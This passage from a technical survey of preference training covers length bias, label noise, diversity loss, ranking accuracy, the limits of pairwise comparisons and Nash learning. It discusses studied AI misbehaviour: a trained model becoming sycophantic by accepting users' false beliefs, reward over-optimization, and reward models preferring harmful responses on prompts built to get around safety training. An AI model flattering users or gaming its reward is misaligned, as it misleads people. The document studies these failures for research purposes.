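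Preference training can teach a model to increase any property that chosen outputs have more of than rejected ones, whether or not raters cared about it. Length is the best-studied example. In one widely used set of dialogue comparisons, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO, and its responses averaged about twice the length of those in the data. Weaker drift penalties produced longer responses.

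The two-stage method has the same weakness. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded from experiments on three data sets that longer outputs account for a surprising share of the gains in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ per token from the reward and derive DPO again. The loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta u_c - \beta u_r + \lambda\,|y_c| - \lambda\,|y_r|\big)$$

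where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected outputs. The sign looks wrong for a penalty, but the extra term works by accounting for part of the preference in advance. Take a pair with a scaled margin of 0.3 and $\lambda = 0.01$. If the chosen output is 20 tokens longer, the margin counts as 0.5, and the weight of the pair in the gradient falls from 0.426 to 0.378. If it is 20 tokens shorter, the margin counts as 0.1 and the weight rises to 0.475.

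On the dialogue data, policies trained this way with a weak drift penalty produced responses about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a strong penalty, but their win rates were close to 20% higher. On Reddit summaries, the gain was close to 15%. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a different correction and reports better results than DPO, with responses 10–40% shorter.

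Controlling length does not prevent over-optimization in general. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty from Park and colleagues, win rates still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply than without it. They also found that small models relied on length much more than large ones did.

Evaluation needs a correction for length too. The regression behind AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate predicts the judge's verdict as

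$$\sigma\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s_\Delta) + \text{instruction}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s_\Delta$ is its standard deviation. The other two terms stand for the quality of the model and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected prediction. If the model term is 0.2, the instruction term is 0, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the judge should prefer it 69% of the time. Without the length term, the figure is 55%.

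In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked it to be concise or detailed. The length-corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected rate can still be manipulated, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's from 23% to 29% just by changing the requested length. A team should therefore report average length next to any win rate.

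### Outputs agree with the user

Raters may also prefer responses that confirm what the user already believes. If the belief is false, a policy that learns this preference becomes sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken guess or an objection such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that accepted the mistake got the higher average reward.

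The size of the effect depends on how often the starting model agrees. Suppose agreeing responses always get 0.1 more reward than correcting ones and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e$, or about 2.72. A model that agreed 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only about 2.7% of the time. Optimization therefore amplifies an existing tendency to agree, but adds little agreement where the starting model was already very likely to correct the user.

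The measured reward gap also predicted how optimization would change sycophancy. As $N$ grew, picking the best of $N$ responses made sycophancy more frequent on prompts where agreement earned more reward and less frequent on the others. Measuring the gap is therefore a useful way to test a reward model before training any policy.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps the policy from becoming more sycophantic than the starting model. In the example, this penalty is 0.1, which exactly cancels the gap. They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. The penalty requires a detector for responses that endorse a false belief, and a policy trained against that detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

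### Some labels are wrong

DPO gives extra weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to their label. This becomes a problem late in training, when a growing share of those pairs have the wrong label. If the policy has a scaled margin of 2 in favour of the better output, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. If the label is flipped, the weight is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, more than seven times as much, and the update favours the worse output.

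When a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the average push towards the better output at scaled margin $m$ is

$$(1 - \epsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \epsilon\,\sigma(m) = 1 - \epsilon - \sigma(m)$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the average push starts at 0.3 instead of 0.5 and reaches zero at a margin of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Random flips therefore slow learning and shrink the margins, but the average push at the start is still in the right direction as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. When each pair has only one label, a large network can also memorize the wrong labels.

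*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit finds the rewards whose predicted preference rates are closest to the rates in the data, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair occurs. The fit cannot separate labeling errors from preferences. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of the labels favor A, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.05.

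Noise-corrected losses build the error rate into the formula. With $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ as the ordinary loss, two common versions are

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,L(m) + \epsilon\,L(-m) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(m) - \epsilon\,L(-m)}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability $1 - \epsilon$ instead of as certain, so the policy stops widening a pair's margin once it predicts the label with that probability. Robust DPO's loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on clean labels. The table gives the weight of a pair when $\epsilon$ is 0.2. A positive weight pushes the policy towards the output labelled as chosen.

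| Scaled margin in favour of the labelled output | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |

Robust DPO gives suspicious pairs even more weight than DPO does and relies on the many correct labels to outweigh them. This removes the bias but makes training noisier. It also never stops widening margins, so it needs another limit on drift.

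Both corrections assume a known error rate that is the same for every pair. Real errors occur mostly on close pairs, a pattern the logistic formula already allows for, and an annotator who disagrees with the majority may have a different preference rather than be mistaken. In B-Pref's robot experiments, label smoothing, which has the same form as cDPO, barely helped with mistaken labels.

A team can estimate the labeling error rate by having a second person label a sample of the pairs. If two people err independently at rate $\epsilon$, they disagree on a share $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ of pairs, so 32% disagreement implies an error rate of 20%. Rechecking the pairs with the highest loss late in training finds flipped labels faster than checking at random, though it also finds pairs that are correctly labeled but hard.

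More data may be enough when the errors are mostly on close pairs. In one test by Aouad and colleagues, Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but the peak reward still grew with the number of comparisons much as it did without the noise.

### Every sample looks the same

A trained policy may answer a request for a joke with the same joke almost every time. Some loss of variety is intended, because training moves probability towards the best outputs. But variety can also fall among equally good outputs if raters prefer familiar text.

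Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They compared responses to the same prompt that annotators had rated equally correct, and found that the ones a base model considered more probable tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. They model the learned reward as the true reward plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The best policy under the drift penalty is then

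$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent exaggerates whatever the reference model already favours. Take four equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| $\alpha$, with $\beta = 0.1$ | Probability of the first joke | Chance that two samples are the same joke |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 39% |
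| 0.5 | 84% | 72% |

A team can also take the measurement in the last column itself, by sampling the same prompts repeatedly before and after training and counting how often two outputs are the same or nearly the same. The comparison should use prompts with many good answers, since agreement is desirable when only one answer is correct. Losing variety is more harmful when training in rounds, because two identical samples can't form a preference pair.

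A larger $\beta$ reduces the exponent, but it also reduces what the policy learns about quality. Sampling at a higher temperature flattens the distribution again, with the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model for several answers with the probability of each, and sample from that list. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one answer directly, without retraining. The prompt doesn't remove the bias in the preference data, and switching to model judges may not either, because they also seem to favour predictable text.

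### The loss is low but the ranking is poor

A policy's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen output a higher probability than the rejected one. The accuracy logged during DPO training is usually the share of pairs in which the chosen output has the higher log-ratio to the reference model, which can be high while ranking accuracy stays low.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that if the reference model's log-probability is $c$ higher for the rejected output than for the preferred one, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

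| $c$ | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.554 |
| 8 | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

Long outputs easily produce differences of 20 or more. Even perfect training leaves some pairs in the wrong order. For example, the shift of 10 that fits a 73.1% preference at $\beta = 0.1$ is not enough if $c$ is 12.

Actual models fall far short of this limit. Open chat models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most of the common data sets. On the AlpacaFarm comparisons, four models scored 53–54% with log-probabilities averaged over length and 40–42% without averaging, partly because the chosen outputs tend to be longer. Perfect training would typically have brought most of them above 90%. DPO training of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had corrected less than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest.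 Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Poor ranking matters most if the policy's probabilities will be used to rank or judge outputs. It matters less for generating text, since the policy may almost never produce either output in a stored pair. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving.

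Rafailov and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between win rate and either the DPO loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is not necessarily the best. Computing $c$ for every pair before training shows which pairs the policy is unlikely to reorder. The ranking study recommends using a stronger reference model or sampling fresh pairs from the current policy.

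### From symptom to remedy

Several of these failures can occur in the same run. Sampling from the policy and reading the outputs is the quickest way to tell most of them apart.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls, and chosen outputs lose probability to worse ones | The two outputs in many pairs are too similar | Log chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, read samples, compute CHES scores | Remove the most similar pairs, or add a likelihood term |
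| Reward rises or loss falls while outputs get worse | Over-optimization | Compare checkpoints using people or a judge not involved in training | Keep an earlier checkpoint, collect more comparisons |
| Outputs grow much longer | Chosen outputs are longer than rejected ones | Compare lengths in the data and in samples, report length-controlled win rates | Length penalty in the loss |
| Policy accepts users' mistakes | Reward model favours agreement | Score agreeing and correcting responses to the same prompts | Penalty on agreement with false beliefs (little tested) |
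| A few pairs keep a very high loss | Wrong labels | Recheck those pairs, label a random sample twice | Correct the labels, or use a noise-corrected loss if errors are random |
| Repeated samples are nearly identical | Preference for typical text, or too weak a drift penalty | Count repeats before and after training | Larger $\beta$, higher temperature, or a prompt that asks for several answers |
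| Loss is low but ranking accuracy is poor | Reference model strongly favours rejected outputs | Compute the reference model's log-probability difference for each pair | Use fresh on-policy pairs or a stronger reference model, and select checkpoints by win rate |

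## What comparisons cannot tell the learner

More data, better labels or earlier stopping can fix most failures of preference training. Some errors would remain even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, because two different sets of preferences can produce exactly the same comparisons. An algorithm given only the comparisons must return the same policy for both sets, and that policy can be wrong for one of them.

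### Two inputs and two models

Suppose a developer must choose between two translation models that differ on only two inputs, a product title and a contract. Model A translates the title better, and model B translates the contract better. The table shows two possible sets of quality scores, in points, that fit this description.

| | A's lead on the title | A's lead on the contract | A's total lead | Results of the comparisons |
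|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gets the contract's expiry date right and A doesn't | +1 | −10 | −9 | One win each |
| A names the right product and B doesn't | +10 | −1 | +9 | One win each |

The developer should choose B in the first case and A in the second. But the comparisons are identical in both cases, and more careful raters would give the same answers.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use the same construction to prove that no algorithm that learns only from such comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof assumes noiseless labels and a single person's preferences, normally the developer's, so the result doesn't depend on rater error or disagreement between people. It also assumes that these preferences over models are consistent enough for a model's value to be the sum, over all prompts,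 of the average reward of its outputs.

Comparisons are insufficient here only because the available models are limited. A policy that could write any output for any prompt would combine B's contract with A's title, and comparisons would be enough to find it. Real networks have limited capacity, and the drift penalty restricts them further, so improving one output can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse output, but the result suggests that such trade-offs are common.

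Noiseless comparisons also leave the scale of each prompt's rewards unknown, and this matters, unlike the unknown constant in those rewards, which is harmless. Multiplying all the rewards for the contract by 10 changes no comparison, but it makes the contract count ten times as much relative to the title.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured how much better one response was than another by asking labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse one with the better one. Unlike points on a 5-point scale, dollar amounts can be compared as ratios, so a \$5 improvement is worth five \$1 improvements. Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation keeps labelers who name large sums from dominating.

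If $w$ is the amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the reward model minimizes

$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2$$

A direct version replaces each reward with $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. The resulting loss is similar to the IPO loss, but its target depends on the payment. With $\beta = 0.1$, a standardized payment of 2 sets a target of 20 for the difference in log-ratios, and a payment of 0.1 sets a target of 1.

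If every pair had a payment and the payments equaled the true differences in value, this training would find the best available model. The labelers stated amounts without spending any money, so the amounts may not equal those differences. The dataset contains over 25,000 judgments on chat responses, and labelers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

In the most direct test, labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on plain comparisons. The two methods favoured different models in only 48 cases. Comparisons usually led to the preferred model in this test, although nothing guaranteed that they would.

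A larger experiment used a reward model's scores as the true values. Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the exact score differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training it only on which score was higher. Perfect measurements of preference intensity could add this much, but human payments are much noisier measurements.

The gains were smaller with the human payments. The model trained on payments favoured the better response in 51.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 51.1% for DPO. Weighting the pairs by payment widened the gap, to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. As intended, the payments had moved training effort from style to more valuable improvements. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 3.8% for DPO and 5.9% for the model trained on payments, so both models were weak.

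Recording preference strength in a few grades provides some of the same information with less effort. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits these grades with ordinal regression, a standard statistical model for ordered categories, instead of adjusting the Bradley–Terry loss by hand.

### When choice frequencies reveal intensity

Real comparisons are noisy, and the noise can reveal how strong a preference is. If the Bradley–Terry formula held for the first case in the table, raters would prefer A's title 73% of the time and B's contract 99.995% of the time. Converting these rates to log-odds would recover the gaps of 1 and 10, and the developer would correctly choose B.

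The learner can infer the size of a gap in value from raters' error rates only if those rates depend on the gap through a known formula that is the same for every prompt, there are enough judgments to estimate the rates, and the judgments come from one set of preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes that many repeated Bradley–Terry choices by a single person would reveal that person's values, up to a constant.

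The Bradley–Terry formula is the most doubtful condition. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the formula gives both improvements the same value. Choice frequencies may measure how easily people see a difference rather than how much it matters.

They also report that the payments did not follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. That evidence is weak because the model describes repeated choices between the same two items and does not predict how gaps in value vary from pair to pair.

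Large gaps are hard to estimate even if the formula is right. With a gap of 5, a hundred independent judgments would be unanimous about half the time, and with a gap of 10 almost always. Most data sets have only one judgment per pair. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but its estimates then depend on how well the network identifies which pairs are similar.

The exact form of the noise also affects what the learner can infer. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose the first output with probability $u_1/(u_1 + u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the two outputs. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give a preference rate of 75%, but so do 0.09 and 0.03. The learner can therefore infer the ratios of values within a prompt from these rates, but not the scale of each prompt's values.

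### Unlimited comparisons and a limited model

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how large the resulting loss can be. In its setting, a pretrained model has a fixed set of strategies for answering, and further training changes only which one it uses for each question. The model can't tell some questions apart, so it must use the same strategy for them. The training algorithm can request as many comparisons as it needs between any two strategies' responses to any question, and the labeler always judges them correctly.

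The following example, simplified from theirs, has three questions that the model cannot tell apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them.

| Question | Value of a direct answer | Value of an answer with checking | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | Direct |
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 | Direct |
| Hard | 0 | 0.9 | With checking |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.7 | |

Checking scores slightly lower than answering directly on easy questions and much higher on hard ones. Its total score is higher, but it loses two of the three comparisons, so an algorithm that counts wins would choose direct answers.

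The theorem shows that, for any pretrained model and any method of learning from noiseless comparisons, there is a measure of quality under which the best reachable model is better than the trained one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of strategies. This result requires far more questions than either strategies or internal categories of questions, since otherwise the model could learn the best strategy for each question separately.

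To prove the theorem, the researchers divide the questions into groups that any trainable version of the model must treat almost alike, then choose a measure of quality that requires a different strategy for each group. If raters choose according to the ratio formula, noise doesn't help, and the factor can grow in proportion to $S$. However, these are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show how often real measures of quality come close to them.

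### Why a score escapes the limit

Scoring each output would settle the example, because direct answers average 0.67 and answers with checking average 0.9. Zhao and colleagues note that even noisy scores are enough, since reinforcement learning with unlimited samples can average out the noise. But the scores must be right on average, and the eBay shoppers' star ratings were not.

Tasks with checkable answers provide such a score automatically. A program earns 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, so the total reward is the number of problems solved. By using these rewards, the developer decides that every problem counts equally, which comparisons alone would leave undecided.

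Comparisons with a tie option would work nearly as well as scores for answers that are either right or wrong, because every win would be by exactly 1 point. Not knowing how much better one response is becomes a more serious problem for research reports, travel plans and creative writing, where quality has many levels and no program can check it. For tasks where only a large difference matters, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labelers to call a tie unless one response is much better.

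A training algorithm can also discard the scale of the rewards it receives. GRPO does this when it divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, which removes much of the information about which prompts offer the largest gains.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the limit particularly affects reasoning, where a habit such as backtracking (going back to correct an earlier step) is often unnecessary but sometimes essential. For each of 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. Because both answers were correct, the test excluded every case in which backtracking would have made the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The test shows that such comparisons can discourage a useful habit, but the researchers did not train a model on them to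 measure how much harm this does.

Adding a small number of scores to the comparisons can help a lot. According to a result from voting theory, a number of scores proportional to $\log^2 S$ keeps the worst-case loss below a constant factor. Raters could supply these scores by flagging especially bad responses or by saying how much better the preferred response is.

### Preferences that form a cycle

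So far, each output has had a true value that comparisons failed to reveal. Sometimes the preferences don't fit any set of values. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula requires the three log-odds to add up to zero, because

$$(q_A - q_B) + (q_B - q_C) + (q_C - q_A) = 0$$

Each log-odds here is 0.85, so they add up to 2.54, and no rewards can reproduce the data.

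Pukdee and colleagues proved that the fit then returns the closest preference rates the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, all three rewards are equal. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, and each of the other two pairs accounts for 10%, the best-fitting rewards are 0.34 for A, 0 for C and −0.34 for B.

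| Preference | Rate in the data | Fit with equal numbers of comparisons | Fit with 80% of comparisons on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 42% |

In the last column, A has the highest reward, although people prefer C to A. If most comparisons had been between B and C, B would have had the highest reward instead. The choice of pairs determined which one got the highest reward, and more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the result look more certain.

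Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated preferences that did not follow the formula. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to those the theory predicted, but the predicted preference rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. The error was 2.8 points on data that followed the formula.

Preferences can also fail to fit the formula without forming a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time, the order is clear, but under the formula the first two rates imply that people prefer A to C 69% of the time.

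A good fit, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee that the rewards measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that data always fit the formula if a developer draws the chosen and rejected outputs independently from two sources. The reward is then

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities that the two sources write $y$. An output that is four times as likely to come from the chosen source gets a reward of 1.39, whether or not it is good. This applies to pairs labelled by model size, as in delta learning, and helps explain how a policy can learn to recognize the writer.

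### Several consistent rankings can make a cycle

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose one third of raters rank three outputs A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce all majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also proves that, with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that raters' rankings come from a random model that includes completely random rankings as a special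 case. Real raters agree that some responses are bad, so cycles may be rarer in practice, and a cycle among responses that the policy never generates does little harm.

The contradictions that Chawla and colleagues found in language models' choices may have a similar origin. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. To explain such patterns, the researchers assume that each choice comes from one of several hidden rankings:

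$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k w_k \left[ \frac{\epsilon_k}{2} + (1 - \epsilon_k)\, \sigma(q_{ik} - q_{jk}) \right]$$

Here $w_k$ is how often ranking $k$ applies, $\epsilon_k$ is the share of choices under it that are random, and $q_{ik}$ is the quality of item $i$ according to it.

In most cases, this mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and on comparing isotope half-lives. A single ranking was enough for some models, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three rankings. The most common, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

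The hidden rankings do not always represent different values. When comparing the populations of US cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like a factual error. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings.

### Raters who want different things

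Even with only two outputs, which cannot form a cycle, combining raters' preferences can hide what matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Users compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students.

Suppose 20% of the users have low incomes and value the information at 10 points, while the other 80% find it a distraction and value it at −1.

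| Group | Share of users | Value of the information | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20% | +10 | With the information |
| Higher income | 80% | −1 | Without it |
| Average or majority | | +1.2 | Without it |

Including the information is better on average, but the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives that answer a reward 1.39 higher, and the policy learns to leave the information out. The same problem arose with the title and the contract, but across prompts rather than groups of people.

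Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by Borda count, the average rate at which each output beats the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every output. Ordinary rater error may roughly meet that condition, but disagreement concentrated on certain outputs does not. No algorithm can recover the ranking by average value in every case from such comparisons alone.

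Adding Bradley–Terry noise to each person's choices does not solve the problem. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person whose values for two outputs are $u_1$ and $u_2$, both between 0 and 1, chooses the first with probability $\sigma(k(u_1 - u_2))$. Suppose $k$ is 5, 20% of people value output A at 1 and B at 0, and 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A wins

$$0.2 \times \sigma(5) + 0.8 \times \sigma(-0.5) = 0.199 + 0.302 = 0.501$$

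of the comparisons, which is almost exactly half. Yet its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for B. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so the minority's strong preference moves the total by less than its size would justify.

If each person supplies only one comparison, every learning method can do this badly. In the worst case, the best policy's average value exceeds the learned policy's by a factor of at least

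$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

which is 2.53 for $k = 5$. Several comparisons per person could help, because a person's other answers may show which group they belong to, but a method has to keep each person's answers together to use this.

A reward model can at least show where raters disagree. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of values for each output instead of a single number. In one version, an output has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring A to B is

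$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

If A and B have means of 1 and 0 and both have standard deviations of 1, this probability is 76%. Raising A's standard deviation to 3 lowers it to 62%.

They tested the method on a data set in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model was not told which criterion applied to each pair. The outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop correctly indicated that the model lacked information that had affected the judgments.

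The predicted range can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts designed to get around safety training, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Another version of the method, which scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. This caution would be harmful in the grant example, because raters disagree about the useful information. Where possible, recording each rater's group or instructions is more reliable, because the context is no longer hidden.

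### A policy that no other policy beats

The main alternative to fitting a reward is to use the preferences themselves as the objective. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two outputs and predicts how often people will prefer the first. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

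where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the rate at which outputs of $\pi$ beat outputs of $\pi'$. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

In the cycle with 70% preferences, a policy that always writes A loses to C 70% of the time. A policy that writes A, B and C a third of the time each wins exactly half of its comparisons with any opponent. These win rates can be calculated without a reward, so the cycle causes no contradiction.

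The equilibrium also changes more gradually with the sizes of the groups being modeled than the output with the highest reward does. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups, making up 29.3%, 35.3% and 35.3% of the population, whose combined preferences form a cycle. The equilibrium policy produces the three outputs 35.3%, 35.3% and 29.3% of the time. Maximizing a Bradley–Terry reward without a drift penalty would always produce the first output, and a small change in group sizes would switch it entirely to the second.

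Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy as follows.

1. Sample an output $y$ from the current policy.
2. Sample an opponent's output $y'$ from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.
3. Ask the preference model how likely people are to prefer $y$ to $y'$.
4. Subtract one half and the drift penalty, and use the result as the reward in a policy gradient step.

The update for one pair is

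$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\left( P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \frac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

If the predicted preference is 0.7, the penalty strength $\tau$ is 0.01 and the log-ratio is 5, the reward is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.15. Because the reward is positive, the step makes $y$ more probable.

Simple self-play can circle the equilibrium without reaching it, as players of rock–paper–scissors do when each keeps switching to beat the other's last move. Mixing in the reference model prevents this. Munos and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, though their proof covers only policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks. Because the last policy converges, the learner doesn't need to store or average earlier ones.

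The researchers tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table shows how often each policy beat a policy trained with a reward model.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the reward-trained policy |
|---|---|
| Current policy only (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the reference model | 59.8% |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.375 | 56.1% |
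| Mixture with a weight of 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Reference model only | 14.8% |

All of these policies beat the starting model at least 94% of the time, so only the comparisons between trained policies show which opponent works best. Mixing a small share of the reference model into the opponent helped, but a large share made the policy much worse. Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't establish an advantage over reward-based training, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

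The theoretical case for Nash learning is stronger when raters disagree. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss matches the unavoidable factor, 2.53 in the example, regardless of the reference model, the drift limit or the choice of pairs. Under the same conditions, the loss from DPO or a Bradley–Terry reward model can grow exponentially with $k$.

Nash learning still can't recover how strongly users prefer one response to another. In the grant example, 80% of users prefer the answer without the information, so the equilibrium always chooses that answer, however much the information matters to the minority. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a drift penalty, Nash learning produces a mixture of responses only if no single response wins a majority against each of the others.

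### The cost of Nash learning

Like any pairwise judge, the preference model has to read two outputs for each comparison. Nash-MD also has to sample the opponent's output, which it draws from a mixture formed by multiplying powers of the two models' probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that sampling exactly from such a mixture is difficult, so practical versions use an approximation.

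A newer method avoids training the policy but requires more computation for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples $N$ outputs from the reference model, compares them in pairs, and computes an equilibrium over them. The number of preference queries per prompt grows with $N^2$.
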